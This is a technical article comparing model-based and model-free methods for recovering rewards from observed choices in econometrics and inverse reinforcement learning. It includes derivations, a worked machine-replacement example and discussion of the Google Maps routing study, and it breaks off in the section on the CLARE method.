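# Recovering Rewards from Behaviour With and Without a Learned Transition Model

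## How a reward is recovered from observed behaviour

Reward recovery means working out what someone wants from a sequence of situations they faced and choices they made. The aim is to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each choice in each situation for how much the chooser gained or lost by it at that moment. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives some typical examples. A labour economist observes workers choosing between job offers and looks for the preferences that explain their choices. A health economist studies physicians' treatment decisions to learn how they trade risk against benefit.

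Econometricians call this problem dynamic discrete choice (DDC) estimation, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and find that the two developed separately but arrived at very similar mathematics. The largest published application they know of comes from Google Maps, where researchers fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

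Rewards are hard to infer from choices because choices also affect the future. An owner who scraps a working machine pays now to have fewer problems later, so the decision reflects both a present cost and a guess about the future. To separate the two, an analyst has to know something about how the world responds to actions. The analyst can estimate those responses first and then infer the reward, or infer the reward directly from recorded pairs of states before and after each action. Choosing between these methods requires understanding where the responses enter the calculation.

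### States, actions and the soft Bellman equation

Both fields describe the situation as a Markov decision process. In each period, the demonstrator (the person or agent being observed) is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$. The action earns a reward $r(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action. A reward $t$ periods away has weight $\beta^t$, where the discount factor $\beta$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward ten periods away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one.

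If the demonstrator always took the best action, everyone in the same state would do the same thing. Real data never look like that. Rawat and Rust call the resulting trouble statistical degeneracy: people in the same recorded state make different choices, and a model of perfect maximisers has no way to explain it. So both fields work with choice probabilities, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, and assume that better actions are likelier without being certain. Three equations carry the whole model:

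$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

$$V(s) = \log \sum_{a} \exp Q(s,a)$$

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \exp Q(s,a')} = \exp\{Q(s,a) - V(s)\}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the long-run value of taking action $a$ now and behaving as usual afterwards. $V(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$ before choosing an action. The third line is the softmax rule, which economists call the multinomial logit. It turns differences in $Q$ into probabilities. Substituting the first line into the second gives the soft Bellman equation, a recursion with $V$ on both sides. It is called "soft" because the log of a sum of exponentials is a smoothed maximum, which exceeds the largest $Q$ by at most the log of the number of actions. For a given reward and given transition probabilities, the recursion has exactly one solution.

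The equations implicitly fix the units of reward, because the data cannot separate the size of the rewards from the amount of noise. A demonstrator with strong preferences and noisy choices behaves exactly like one with weaker preferences and less noisy choices. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) follow the usual practice of setting the noise scale to one and measuring all rewards in those units. They also treat $\beta$ as known, because learning it from choices requires further assumptions. Strictly, the $p$ in these equations is what the demonstrator believed it to be, but analysts mostly assume that this belief matches the true $p$, an assumption called rational expectations.

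### Two readings of the same randomness

In the econometric account, the demonstrator's choices look random only to the analyst. Each action carries, besides $r(s,a)$, a private shock $\varepsilon(a)$ that the demonstrator sees and the analyst does not, such as a mood, a phone call, or a spare part that happened to be in stock. The demonstrator adds up everything, including the shock, and always takes the best action. If the shocks are independent across actions and periods and follow the Gumbel distribution, also called type I extreme value, averaging over them gives exactly the softmax rule.

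In maximum-entropy IRL, the demonstrator itself randomises, and there are no hidden shocks. It randomises because its objective includes a bonus for the entropy of the choice probabilities, $-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log \pi(a\mid s)$, which is largest when all actions are equally likely.

These two demonstrators obey the same equations, and Rawat and Rust explain the connection. When shocks have mean zero, the average shock attached to an action, *given that the demonstrator chose it*, is $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For example, an action chosen one time in ten has an average shock of 2.30 on the occasions when it is chosen. Averaging this quantity over all the actions, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the entropy. The entropy bonus that one field adds to the objective therefore equals the average shock that the other field's demonstrator receives from the chosen actions.

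*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model* (Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, 2026) writes the two systems side by side, and their equations match when the shocks have mean zero and the entropy bonus has weight one. The standard Gumbel distribution has mean 0.577, and using it instead would raise every $V$ by 5.77 when $\beta = 0.9$ without changing any choice. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) compares maximum causal entropy IRL with the nested fixed-point method, the classic econometric procedure that re-solves the soft Bellman equation at every step of a likelihood search. When the reward is a weighted sum of known features, both methods follow the same gradient, which is the feature totals in the data minus those the current reward would produce.

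However, a softmax formula alone does not guarantee the equivalence. The 2008 version of maximum-entropy IRL maximised the entropy of whole trajectories, which counts the environment's randomness as if the demonstrator had chosen it. Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model towards risk-seeking when transitions are random. The later "causal" version counts only the randomness in the choices. Bayesian IRL, another early method, applies a softmax to values computed for a perfect maximiser, which amounts to treating the randomness in choices as error. Both the 2008 version and Bayesian IRL produce different numbers from the soft Bellman equation.

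Rawat and Rust doubt the entropy interpretation as psychology because it is unclear why people would care how random their own habits are. One answer treats entropy as the cost of gathering information before choosing, but they point out that this argument covers only a single choice, not a sequence of them. The disagreement mostly doesn't matter for reward recovery, since the entropy and random-shock interpretations yield the same rewards from the same data. It would matter to someone who wanted to use $V$ as a measure of welfare, because a lucky shock is a real gain, while a taste for randomness is harder to justify counting as one.

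### Imitation, reward recovery and prediction

Three different jobs go under the heading of learning from a demonstrator, and success at one is easy to mistake for success at another.

Imitation needs only $\pi$, which an analyst can estimate by counting how often each action occurs in each state or by training a classifier to predict the action from the state. Recovering $r$ requires satisfying the soft Bellman equation as well as matching the choice frequencies. Kang and colleagues show that imitation is strictly easier, because every solution of the reward problem also solves the imitation problem but the reverse does not hold. A recovered reward that reproduces behaviour perfectly therefore solves the imitation problem but may not solve the reward problem.

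A counterfactual is a prediction of what the demonstrator would do, or how well off they would be, if the rewards, the available actions or the dynamics changed. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change with their circumstances, so a copied rule predicts poorly in new ones. The hope is that the underlying reward stays the same.

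Denmark's car tax, an example from Rawat and Rust, shows how recovering a reward differs from imitating behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower one would do. A model that perfectly imitated Danish drivers under that tax could not have shown this either. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead used behaviour under the existing tax to estimate what car owners want, then computed how the same owners would behave under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could leave most citizens better off, raise total revenue and cut carbon dioxide emissions.

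### Why behaviour does not fix the reward

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to one, so they supply only $n(k-1)$ free numbers. Cao and colleagues count a shortfall of $n$, one for each state. More data will not help, because the count already assumes the analyst knows the choice probabilities and the transitions exactly.

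The missing numbers enter the reward in a specific way. Take any function $c(s)$ of the state and form

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,c(s').$$

This change is called potential shaping, and it does not change behaviour. The demonstrator receives $c(s)$ for being in state $s$, but a discounted $c(s)$ was already subtracted from the reward for the step into $s$. Along any path these terms cancel in pairs until only $c$ of the starting state remains, and no action can alter the starting state. In the equations above, $Q(s,a)$ rises by $c(s)$ for every action in state $s$, and so does $V(s)$. The differences in $Q$ between actions stay the same, and the softmax rule depends only on those differences.

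The idea goes back to 1999, when Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that additions of this kind never change which policy is optimal. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, other additions might. For softmax demonstrators there is a neater result. Cao and colleagues show that an analyst may pick *any* function $v(s)$ whatsoever as the value function, and exactly one reward will then produce both that value function and the observed choices:

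$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Setting $v$ to zero everywhere leaves $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s)$. This reward always fits the data perfectly, but it rests on the implausible assumption that demonstrators want to do whatever they usually do for its own sake and value every state equally.

van der Laan and colleagues state the converse as well: every reward that produces the same behaviour belongs to this shaping family. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite tables to much more general state and action spaces over a finite horizon, and adds one further freedom. The reward can take any value at all in places that the demonstrator's behaviour never reaches.

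The reward would be even more ambiguous without the softmax. If the demonstrator were a perfect maximiser, the data would show only which action is best in each state, and a reward of zero everywhere would be consistent with any behaviour, since every action would then be optimal. Softmax choices also show *how much* better one action is than another, which narrows the ambiguity to one number per state.

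Some questions can be answered despite the ambiguity, such as which of two decision rules would give the demonstrator more reward. Shaping adds the same amount to both totals, the average of $c$ over starting states, so the difference between them stays the same. Van der Laan and colleagues prove this, as does *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). Even the reward $\log\pi$ therefore ranks decision rules correctly. The proof holds the discount factor and the transition probabilities fixed. If the transition probabilities change, the shaping terms no longer cancel, because the shaping formula uses the old $p$.

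### The anchor action and the inversion

To identify a single reward, the analyst has to supply $n$ numbers from another source. The traditional way is to use an anchor action, whose reward the analyst already knows in every state. In *Deep PQR*, Geng, Nassif and colleagues (2020) suggest that the natural anchor is the action of doing nothing. For example, a firm that stays out of a market earns nothing from it in any state.

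Some problems have no suitable anchor action. The demonstrator may rarely take the candidate action, which leaves little data on what follows it, and a continuous action such as a drug dose may have no obvious reference point. Both *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* and van der Laan and colleagues therefore allow a looser condition, in which the analyst knows only a weighted average of the actions' rewards in each state. The anchor condition is the special case in which one action has all the weight.

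Kang and colleagues remark that neither the choice of anchor nor the reward assigned to it affects the fit, so an analyst who wants only some reward compatible with the data can choose arbitrarily. But Rawat and Rust call the assumption "far from innocuous", because an analyst who wants the true rewards needs the right anchor. A wrong anchor still yields a member of the shaping family, so the model fits equally well, but its rewards are false and its counterfactual predictions may be too. The observed behaviour cannot reveal the mistake, so support for an anchor has to come from elsewhere, such as a price list, an accounting record, or a good argument that doing nothing has zero reward.

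Cao and colleagues prove that observing the same demonstrator under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. This reduces the outside knowledge an analyst needs, but few analysts can make such observations.

With an anchor $a_s$ in hand, the recovery runs backwards through the three equations. The choice probabilities come first, because they give differences in value directly:

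$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,a_s) = \log \pi(a\mid s) - \log \pi(a_s\mid s).$$

No transition probability appears here. Next, the anchor turns differences into levels. The softmax rule implies $V(s) = Q(s,a_s) - \log\pi(a_s\mid s)$, and writing out $Q$ for the anchor action gives

$$V(s) = r(s,a_s) - \log \pi(a_s\mid s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a_s)\,V(s').$$

Everything on the right is known except $V$, so there are $n$ linear equations in $n$ unknowns, with a single solution because $\beta$ is below one. Geng and colleagues describe this step as solving a decision process with only one available action, which helps explain why it is much easier than an ordinary planning problem. This step uses only the transitions that follow the anchor.

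The soft Bellman equation then gives up the remaining rewards:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

Here the transitions after every other action come in, one action at a time.

The response of the world thus enters twice, each time as an average of $V$ over possible next states, and the methods differ in how they compute this average. A model-based method uses a transition model, a set of probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ that the analyst either knows or has estimated. A model-free method does without these probabilities and estimates the average directly from recorded triples of state, action and next state, for instance by training a regression to predict $V(s')$ from $s$ and $a$. These terms follow machine-learning usage. Rawat and Rust warn that econometricians often call any method built on historical data model-based, because one *could* estimate $p$ from the same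 records.

### A machine with two states

In a small constructed example, the inversion recovers the cost of running a machine in each of two states, good and worn. Each period the owner keeps or replaces the machine, and the discount factor is 0.9. Replacing earns a known $-3$ in either state and leads to a good machine next period, so replacing is the anchor. If the owner keeps the machine, a good one becomes worn with probability 0.2 and otherwise stays good, while a worn one stays worn. In the records, the owner replaces a good machine with probability 0.1 and a worn one with probability 0.5.

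The first step is to find the difference in value between the two actions in each state. In the good state, keeping is worth $\log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20$ more than replacing. In the worn state, the owner chooses each action half the time, so the two actions have the same value.

For the levels, apply the anchor equation to the good state. Replacing a good machine leads back to the good state, so only one unknown appears:

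$$V(\text{good}) = -3 - \log 0.1 + 0.9\,V(\text{good}).$$

Since $-\log 0.1 = 2.303$, this says $0.1\,V(\text{good}) = -0.697$, and $V(\text{good}) = -6.97$. Replacing a worn machine also leads to the good state, so

$$V(\text{worn}) = -3 - \log 0.5 + 0.9 \times (-6.974) = -3 + 0.693 - 6.277 = -8.58.$$

A good machine is therefore worth 1.61 more to the owner than a worn one. This gap is $\log(0.5/0.1)$, the log of how many times more likely the owner is to replace a worn machine than a good one.

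Now the rewards for keeping. The softmax rule gives $Q(\text{worn, keep}) = V(\text{worn}) + \log 0.5 = -9.277$, and a kept worn machine stays worn, so

$$r(\text{worn, keep}) = -9.277 - 0.9 \times (-8.584) = -1.55.$$

In the good state, $Q(\text{good, keep}) = V(\text{good}) + \log 0.9 = -7.080$. Here two next states are possible:

$$r(\text{good, keep}) = -7.080 - 0.9 \times \left[\,0.8 \times (-6.974) + 0.2 \times (-8.584)\,\right] = -0.51.$$

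Running a worn machine costs the owner about one unit more per period than running a good one.

These rewards depend on the anchor, and other rewards that fit the behaviour are easy to find. The table compares the recovered reward with two alternatives: the logs of the choice probabilities, and the reward an analyst would recover by assuming that replacing a *worn* machine earns $-4$, for example because it is harder to remove.

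| State and action | Recovered reward | Log of choice probability | Reward if replacing a worn machine earns −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, keep | −0.51 | −0.11 | −0.33 |
| Good, replace | −3.00 | −2.30 | −3.00 |
| Worn, keep | −1.55 | −0.69 | −1.65 |
| Worn, replace | −3.00 | −0.69 | −4.00 |

The rewards in all three columns lead the owner to replace a good machine one time in ten and a worn one half the time. The last column is the first column after shaping by $c(\text{good}) = 0$ and $c(\text{worn}) = -1$. Changing the anchor only for worn machines also changed the apparent cost of running a good one, because a good machine may become worn.

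The wear probability of 0.2 is used only once, in the last step for the good state. The value differences used no transitions. Both values, $-6.97$ and $-8.58$, required only the fact that replacing leads to a good machine, and the reward for keeping a worn machine required only the fact that it stays worn. An analyst who had the wrong wear probability would therefore get $r(\text{good, keep})$ wrong and every other number right.

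## The case for estimating the transition model first

Two owners who dislike breakdowns equally will replace their machines at different rates if one of them has machines that wear out faster. Structural econometricians have therefore traditionally estimated owners' expectations about wear separately, as $p(s'\mid s,a)$, and then looked for the reward that explains the choices given those probabilities. Some machine-learning researchers agree with this approach. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, point out that what an expert seems to want depends closely on how the expert thinks the world works, and that a poor model of the world can make errors in the reward worse. They therefore build the model more carefully.

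An analyst can check a transition model before relying on it. A mechanic can dispute a wear probability of 0.2, and the analyst can test it against next year's records. A regression that predicts $V(s')$ directly mixes the wear rate with the owner's values, and nobody has outside knowledge of that mixture. An explicit model can also make the estimates more precise. Rawat and Rust cite the economists Adusumilli and Eckardt, who developed a model-free estimator and accept that it is less precise than full maximum likelihood when the transitions follow a known formula. This precision advantage reverses as the formula gets more complicated.

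The model is also useful after the reward is known, because the analyst can simulate from it. Rawat and Rust observe that most successful recent applications of reinforcement learning, which trains a decision rule by trial and error against a reward, simulate outcomes from a model. This holds even when the learning rule itself does not use the transition probabilities. Early trial and error produces bad decisions, which matter little in a simulator but a great deal when they affect people. Economists have the same reason to simulate a tax before a government adopts it.

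### Solving the decision problem at every guess

The standard econometric method comes from a study of bus maintenance. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, Rust (1987) modelled how Harold Zurcher, the superintendent of maintenance at a bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace each engine. Zurcher's problem was much like that of the machine owner above. Rust explains in *Nested Fixed Point Maximum Likelihood Algorithm* that such problems generally have no closed-form solution, so a computer has to solve them numerically.

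The method looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the records most probable. For demonstrators $i$ and periods $t$, the likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \prod_{i}\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it})\; p_\theta(s_{it}\mid s_{i,t-1},a_{i,t-1}).$$

An outer loop sets a value of $\theta$. An inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation for that $\theta$, which gives $Q_\theta$ and, through the softmax rule, the choice probabilities $\pi_\theta$. The outer loop then evaluates the likelihood, adjusts $\theta$ to increase it, and repeats the process.

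The transition probabilities enter this calculation twice. The second factor contains the probability of each recorded change of state, and $\pi_\theta$ also depends on the transition probabilities because the soft Bellman equation averages future value over them. An analyst can separate the two uses by fitting $p$ to the recorded transitions alone, then holding it fixed while searching for the reward. If the analyst maximises the whole product instead, the choices also influence the estimate of $p$. Some later methods use this influence to estimate what demonstrators believed.

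Most of the computing time goes into the inner loop. The simplest way to solve the soft Bellman equation is to substitute a guess for $V$ into the right-hand side, take the result as the next guess, and repeat. Each pass takes about $k n^2$ operations for $n$ states and $k$ actions, and multiplies the error by $\beta$. In the bus study the preferred monthly discount factor was 0.9999, so dividing the error by ten takes about 23,000 passes. Newton's method needs only a few steps, but each one solves a system of $n$ linear equations, which takes around $n^3$ operations. With a thousand states, each step takes around a billion operations, and the steps must be repeated for every $\theta$ that the outer loop tries.

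The number of states is the larger problem. A state described by six continuous variables, each cut into ten intervals, has a million possible values, and one Newton step would take $10^{18}$ operations. Rawat and Rust describe several ways to reduce the work. One treats the values as extra unknowns and imposes the soft Bellman equation as a constraint, but it is only about as fast as the nested method with Newton steps. They also cite a 2026 estimator by Oğuz and Bray that avoids the inner loop, with reported speed-ups of up to a thousandfold.

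### Using the observed choices as the forecast

In 1993 the economists Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller found a way to solve the decision problem far less often. Valuing an action requires knowing what the demonstrator will do afterwards. The nested method recomputes this for each candidate reward, whereas Hotz and Miller estimated it from the records of behaviour. The analyst then evaluates a known pattern of behaviour, which is a linear problem and much easier than finding the best pattern.

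The method begins by estimating the choice probabilities $\hat\pi$ and the transition probabilities $\hat p$ from the records, for example by counting. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ known features, $r_\theta(s,a) = \sum_j \theta_j f_j(s,a)$. For each feature, the analyst solves

$$R_j(s,a) = f_j(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \hat\pi(a'\mid s')\,R_j(s',a').$$

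$R_j(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of feature $j$ after the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then behaves as usual. The average shock attached to a chosen action is $-\log\hat\pi$, so solving one more linear system of the same kind gives $Q_\varepsilon(s,a)$, the expected total of future private shocks. The value of an action is then $\sum_j \theta_j R_j(s,a) + Q_\varepsilon(s,a)$, and an ordinary logit regression with the $R_j$ as explanatory variables estimates $\theta$.

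In the two-state machine, for example, one feature equals one whenever the owner runs a worn machine. With the replacement rates and wear probability given earlier, keeping a worn machine leads to an expected 2.66 discounted periods of running a worn machine, including the current one. Replacing it leads to 1.02 rather than zero, because the new machine will wear out too. The regression estimates how unpleasant the additional 1.63 periods must be for the owner to replace a worn machine half the time, after allowing for everything else that differs between the two actions.

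Here the transition probabilities enter only through the linear systems, which the analyst solves before the search for $\theta$ begins. According to Rawat and Rust, this requires solving $K+1$ systems, each with as many equations as there are states, or only one system if the analyst has an anchor action. The method saves computation but is less precise, because noise in $\hat\pi$ passes into the explanatory variables. The problem is worst for rare actions. If the records contain no example of an action in some state, simple counting gives it probability zero, and $-\log 0$ is infinite.

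Victor Aguirregabiria and Pedro Mira later reduced the loss by repeating the procedure. After estimating $\theta$, the analyst computes the choice probabilities it implies, uses them in place of $\hat\pi$, and estimates $\theta$ again. If the estimates converge, they converge to the one the nested method would have given for the choice part of the likelihood, usually after solving far fewer large linear systems. Repeating the procedure does not correct an error in $\hat p$, which stays fixed throughout.

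### A road network as the transition model

Sometimes the analyst already knows the dynamics. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), the routing study from the previous section, the states are road segments and the actions are turns between them. A driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left, so every transition probability is zero or one and there is no need to average over next states. The researchers took this model, with about 200 million states, from the Google Maps road graph and used trips from a two-week period.

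They had a practical reason to learn a reward instead of copying drivers' choices. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a table of choice probabilities needs an entry for every combination of segment, turn and destination. With 200 million segments and three turns at each, that is about $10^{17}$ entries. A table of rewards needs only 600 million, because the reward for each road doesn't depend on the destination. Google can compute the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search to find the best route between any two places.

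Training still required solving a planning problem for each trip, but knowing the road network let the researchers reduce the computation. They gave each region its own reward model and merged road segments that had only one way out. They also used the full softmax calculation for only the first few turns and assumed that the driver took the best route from there, which Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for shortest paths, finds with little computation. Using the softmax for the first ten turns gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70 per cent faster than when the softmax covered the whole trip. The final model took 1.4 years of GPU time to train.

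The gains of 16 per cent for driving and 24 per cent for mopeds and scooters are relative to a baseline that combines predicted travel time with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns. For driving, the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the driver's own rose from 42.8 to 49.6 per cent worldwide. The choice of IRL algorithm made little difference, since the next-best came within half a per cent of the best. In the nine test cities, most of the improvement came from giving every road segment its own reward parameter in addition to general features such as distance and speed limit.

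Those parameters did not always reflect preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. Drivers used the road, so the fitted model gave that segment a large positive reward, which offset the map error and improved the routes. The researchers could trace the problem because they had an explicit map to compare with the rewards.

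The driving study is limited evidence for estimating a transition model first, because nobody had to estimate one. Traffic is the uncertain part of driving, and the study accounts for it through a predicted travel time in the reward, outside the transition probabilities. The study shows that reward recovery can work at very large scale when the dynamics are known and deterministic. A hospital has no equivalent of the road graph, so its analysts would have to learn the dynamics from records.

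### Learning the model and allowing for its mistakes

Zeng and colleagues call their method for this situation Offline ML-IRL. "Offline" means the analyst works from fixed records and cannot test actions in the real environment, and "ML" stands for maximum likelihood. The method uses two sets of records. It learns the dynamics from the first, which contains transitions $(s,a,s')$ from any source, including poor performers. The second contains the demonstrator's trajectories, sometimes only one run of a thousand steps.

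The first task is to train several neural networks separately on the transitions. Each network takes a state and action and predicts a Gaussian distribution over the next state, with a mean and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_i(s,a)$. Together they form an ensemble, which supplies both the transition model $\hat p$ and a measure of how far to trust it. In one version the measure is

$$U(s,a) = -\max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a)\rVert,$$

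where the norm gives the overall size of the matrix. This is the conservative penalty. $U$ is never positive, and it lowers the payoff in places where some network predicts a wide spread of outcomes. The purpose is to keep simulated behaviour away from regions where the model may be badly wrong. However, a wide spread can also mean that the outcome really is unpredictable, so this version penalises some risky actions however many records there are of them.

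Next comes a problem with two levels. The lower level takes a reward $r_\theta$ as given and finds the softmax behaviour $\pi_\theta$ that is best in the learned, penalised world:

$$Q_\theta(s,a) = r_\theta(s,a) + U(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} \hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\theta(s').$$

The upper level chooses $\theta$ to make the demonstrator's actual choices as likely as possible under that behaviour:

$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

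Apart from the penalty, this is the nested fixed-point method with $\hat p$ estimated beforehand. Because the state spaces are far too large for exact solutions, the algorithm alternates between small improvements to $\pi_\theta$ and small adjustments to $\theta$. In the experiments, the policy was trained on 20 simulated episodes before each adjustment of the reward.

The adjustment to the reward follows a simple gradient:

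$$\nabla \hat L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The demonstrator's trajectories come from the real world, while the simulated ones come from running $\pi_\theta$ inside the learned model. A gradient step raises the reward where the demonstrator's trajectories pass more often than the simulated ones, and lowers it where they pass less often. When the reward is linear in known features, this amounts to matching feature totals, as in maximum causal entropy IRL. Zeng and colleagues prove that, in this linear case, any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum.

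The hat on $\hat L$ marks a small substitution. Under the softmax rule, $\log\pi_\theta$ is $Q_\theta - V_\theta$, so adding it up along a trajectory brings in each future value twice. It comes in with a plus sign inside $Q_\theta$, averaged over the *learned* transitions, and with a minus sign at the state that the demonstrator *really* reached. If the two sets of transitions agreed, these terms would cancel on average and leave the surrogate objective

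$$\hat L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t\{r_\theta(s_t,a_t) + U(s_t,a_t)\}\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big],$$

which is what the algorithm maximises. Lemma 1 gives the part that fails to cancel:

$$L(\theta) = \hat L(\theta) + \frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\Big[\sum_{s'} V_\theta(s')\,\{\hat p(s'\mid s,a) - p(s'\mid s,a)\}\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the discounted frequency with which the demonstrator visits each state and action. Lemma 2 turns this into a bound by replacing $V_\theta$ with the largest value it could take:

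$$|L(\theta)-\hat L(\theta)| \le \frac{\beta\, C_v}{1-\beta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d}\big[\lVert p(\cdot\mid s,a)-\hat p(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_1\big], \qquad C_v = \frac{C_r + C_u + \log k}{1-\beta}.$$

$C_r$ and $C_u$ are the largest possible sizes of the reward and the penalty, and $k$ is the number of actions. The norm sums the absolute errors in the predicted probabilities over all next states.

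Errors in the model count only in proportion to how often the demonstrator visits the place where they occur. The sample bound follows from this. Let $\Omega$ be the set of state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits and $S_E$ the set of states. In a finite table, with enough records of every pair in $\Omega$ and a total of at least

$$\frac{4\beta^2 C_v^2\, c^2\,|\Omega|\,|S_E|}{(1-\beta)^2\,\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{|\Omega|}{\delta}$$

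transitions, the reward that maximises $\hat L$ comes within $\epsilon$ of the highest achievable $L$, with probability at least $1-\delta$. The constant $c$ depends only on the required confidence. States that the demonstrator never reaches do not appear in the formula at all, so a doctor's preferences might be recoverable without records of treatments that no competent doctor would give.

### What the guarantee leaves open

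The bound is very loose at realistic sample sizes. $C_v$ contains a further factor of $1/(1-\beta)$, so raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the required number of transitions by about 12,000. For the two-state machine, with rewards no larger than 3 and no penalty, an average model error of 0.01 allows $L$ and $\hat L$ to differ by up to 3.3, while the true reward's likelihood is only 2.8 higher than that of an owner who tosses a coin every period. At this level of accuracy, the bound is too loose to distinguish the right answer from random behaviour, although the method may do much better than the theorem guarantees.

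The condition on visited pairs is also stricter than it sounds, because a softmax demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability in every state. $\Omega$ therefore includes even actions taken one time in a million. The lemmas give these actions almost no weight, but the sample bound requires as many records of them as of any other action.

A deeper limitation is that the theorem judges rewards only under the learned, penalised model, including its mistakes. $L(\theta)$ measures how well a reward explains the observed choices, assuming that the person making them plans inside that model. This is why accuracy elsewhere seems unnecessary. Suppose nurses almost never give two particular drugs together because the combination is dangerous, and the learned model, fitted without any records of the combination, predicts that nothing will happen. The fitted reward can then explain the nurses'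 behaviour by making the act of giving both drugs unpleasant in itself. The likelihood would be excellent, but an analyst would wrongly conclude that nurses dislike giving the drugs together, rather than that they fear harming the patient.

With a flexible reward, this can happen under any transition model whatsoever. The formula of Cao and colleagues from the previous section carries over directly. For any $\hat p$, any penalty $U$ and any function $v$, the reward

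$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}\hat p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s') - U(s,a)$$

reproduces the demonstrator's choices exactly. Its likelihood gap is zero even if $\hat p$ is nonsense. Bounding the gap therefore puts no bound on the distance between the fitted reward and the true one. A reward built from a few fixed features has less freedom, and a bad model may then show up as a poor fit, but it may also just distort the weights on the features.

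The theorem Zeng and colleagues prove is about imitation. If the demonstrator's choices match those of the best $\theta$, a small likelihood gap means that the fitted choice probabilities are close to the demonstrator's, on average over the states the demonstrator visits. To test the reward separately, they learned it from one set of records, used it to label transitions in another, and then trained a new policy on those transitions. The new policy did about as well as one learned directly from demonstrations. This is encouraging, but both sets came from the same simulated robots with the same physics, where any member of the shaping family would rank policies correctly.

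### How the penalty gets into the reward

The conservative penalty causes a further problem if the demonstrator did not share the analyst's caution. The likelihood depends on $r_\theta$ and $U$ only through their sum. If the demonstrator entered uncertain states freely, the sum has to be high enough there to explain that behaviour. Since $U$ is negative, the fitted reward has to be too high by $|U|$.

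In the machine example, suppose the analyst has few records of worn machines in use and sets $U(\text{worn, keep}) = -0.5$, with no penalty anywhere else. The owner knows these machines well and doesn't care how many records the analyst has, so the choices still imply a total of $-1.55$ for running a worn machine, and the fitted reward is $-1.05$. The fitted gap in reward between running a good machine and running a worn one is then about half what it would be without the penalty.

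The model predicts the owner's behaviour correctly as long as the penalty stays in place. If the analyst then collects more data, becomes confident about worn machines and drops the penalty, but keeps the fitted reward, the model predicts that the owner will replace a worn machine 28 per cent of the time. The true figure is still 50 per cent, because neither the owner nor the machines have changed.

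Some demonstrators do avoid unfamiliar situations, and a model of their behaviour should include some penalty for this. But $U$ measures what the *analyst's* networks cannot predict. An experienced surgeon may know an operation well even if it appears only twice in the database. Anyone who reads the fitted reward as a preference therefore needs a reason to think that the demonstrator was unsure in the same situations where $U$ is high, and to about the same degree.

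### Putting the caution inside the reward

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, also begin by learning an ensemble of transition models, but they build the caution into the reward itself. Their method alternates between improving a policy in the learned model and updating the reward to reduce

$$Z\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrator}}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all records}}[w(s,a)\,r] + Z\,\psi(r).$$

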